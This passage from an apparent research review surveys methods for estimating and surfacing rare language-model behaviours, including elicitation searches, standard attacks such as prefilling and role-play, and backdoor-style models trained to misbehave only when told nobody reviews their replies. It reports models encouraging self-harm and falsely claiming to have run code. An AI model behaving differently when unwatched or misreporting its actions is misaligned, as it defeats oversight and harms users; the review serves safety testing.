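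One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then gives less weight to those the search made more common, much as Xun and colleagues weighted prompted replies. The other extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Its main version splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 65,536 inputs, this gives over four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would make the model output the token.

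Both approaches outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the token, so it may give no useful estimate for behaviours that are very hard to elicit. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other approach for this reason.

They are interested in such low frequencies because a rare input can become common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before that year, its bad behaviour would have a default frequency close to zero. From then on, the frequency could be very high, without any change to the model.

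Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured rare behaviour in ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked at replies that are far too long and, in the open-weight models, at replies that repeat themselves. The measure of length is the number of tokens. The measure of repetition is

1 − D<sub>2</sub> × D<sub>3</sub> × D<sub>4</sub>,

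where D<sub>n</sub> is the number of different n-token sequences in the reply divided by the total number of n-token sequences. A reply that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 0. If half of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 0.875.

Their method finds the extreme replies in stages. In an invented example, the researchers want to know how often replies exceed 10,000 tokens. They start with random prompts and keep the tenth that give the longest replies, which might all exceed 800 tokens. They then make small changes to those prompts, discard any whose reply falls below 800 tokens, and again keep the top tenth. If 20 per cent of the prompts give replies over 10,000 tokens after three such rounds, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. In practice, the method needed as few as 200 replies in some cases.

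The estimates differed substantially between models. They also differed for the same model when the researchers changed the source of the prompts. A program generated each prompt by turning random numbers into tokens from a separate language model's vocabulary, and each such model gave a different mix of prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviours occur in real use. For the same reason, the figures are not default frequencies.

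### Ordinary-looking prompts with unusual replies

The prompts in the last two studies look nothing like what people type. In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trained language models to bring out a specified behaviour with prompts that a real user might plausibly write. According to a profile of the lab in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, this method uncovered previously unknown behaviours in Llama, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

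Such a search is difficult mainly because nearly every prompt fails, so the program cannot tell whether it is getting closer. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that the lab solved this by using a second model to propose replies and calculating a lower bound on how strongly the tested model tends towards the behaviour. For example, if the tested model gives a certain harmful reply a probability of one in a billion, the probability of any harmful reply on that prompt is at least one in a billion. A change to the prompt that raises this bound to one in a million is progress, even if no sampled reply has been harmful.

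For the WeirdChat catalogue, Chowdhury and colleagues used two kinds of search. One used information from inside the model to gradually change prompts and bring them closer to producing a behaviour. The other wrote and tested a very large number of prompts. A judge model then checked each reply against a list of yes-or-no questions. People had helped refine these questions because the searches kept exploiting loopholes. For example, an early version of the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm.

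Some of the prompts give no hint of what they will produce. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when a user asked in English about the ethics of throwing someone off an overcrowded lifeboat. Inkling, another open-weight model, made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. The catalogue's rates start at about 1 per cent, but they are for prompts that the searches selected because they produced the behaviour. The catalogue gives no rates for the same behaviours on ordinary requests. Schwettmann notes that the earlier searches also do not show how likely the situations they found are in real use.

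*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of three behaviours that are presumably all very rare in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on ordinary prompts. On the paper's test prompts, the model never falsely claimed to have run code, but the WeirdChat search had found prompts on which it did. The search found no prompts that made the model lash out at the user in anger or recommend hard drugs, though, as with the failed searches for single words, such prompts may still exist.

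Kane and colleagues then trained the model on examples of each behaviour while letting only a small random share of the trainable weights change. With 5 per cent of these weights, training the model to claim falsely that it had run code was 64 per cent as effective as with all of them. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero. The model seems to have needed much less change to learn the false claims about running code than its replies to the test prompts suggested.

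However, this kind of training does not measure how hard a behaviour is to prompt. Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to express distress about as fully with 5 per cent of its weights as with all of them. It needed at least 25 per cent to learn to answer English questions in Greek to a similar degree, though it could presumably have done so without this training if asked.

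In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the replies. For example, one version stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Five comparison models behaved well under every system prompt. The researchers then tried ten standard attacks on all ten models, such as writing the start of the reply for the model or asking it to play a character. The two groups misbehaved at indistinguishable rates. So the researchers could not tell from default frequency or from these ten attacks which models would misbehave under the right system prompt.

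### What the variation says about the rival accounts

The prompt-conditioned account, under which each prompt has its own distribution of replies, easily explains these differences. The competition account can also allow for them if prompts carry different amounts of evidence, but it could not have predicted a reply in Russian to an English question about lifeboats, because nothing in the question suggests Russian.

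On the other hand, the searches kept only a few prompts out of a vast number. Whenever prompts vary, we should expect some extreme cases, even if the starting odds matter a great deal. Suppose a behaviour has odds of one in a million on a typical prompt, and the log odds (base 10) vary between prompts in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. One prompt in 100,000 will then produce the behaviour at least 71 per cent of the time. If the behaviour is ten times rarer on a typical prompt but varies just as much, that figure is 20 per cent. If the typical odds stay at one in a million but the standard deviation is only 0.5, the figure is about 1 in 7,400.

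In this example, rarity makes a behaviour harder to find, as the competition account predicts, but variation between prompts matters more. None of these studies compares many behaviours to see whether the rarer ones vary as much as the common ones. Researchers could test this by measuring each behaviour's average and ten highest elicitation probabilities on the same ordinary prompts, then running an automated search for each behaviour with the same budget. If the averages predicted which searches succeed, that would support the competition account, but if only the highest values did, default frequency would be the wrong thing to measure.

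Jones and colleagues' results count against the most extreme version of the prompt-conditioned account, in which a model's behaviour on one prompt gives no information about its behaviour on another. Measurements on 1,000 queries helped to forecast the highest probability among tens of thousands of others. But this regularity holds for a whole population of similar queries, and the method cannot identify which query will elicit the behaviour.

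Anthropic has developed a method of searching for whole categories of user queries in which a model often violates a written description of its intended character. It samples many queries from each category and averages the results, so a single unusual prompt has little influence. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues estimate how much each of 12 features of a situation changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. If effects like these carried over to new situations, a tester could use a new prompt's features to estimate how likely it is to produce a behaviour, even if that behaviour had never appeared in ordinary testing.
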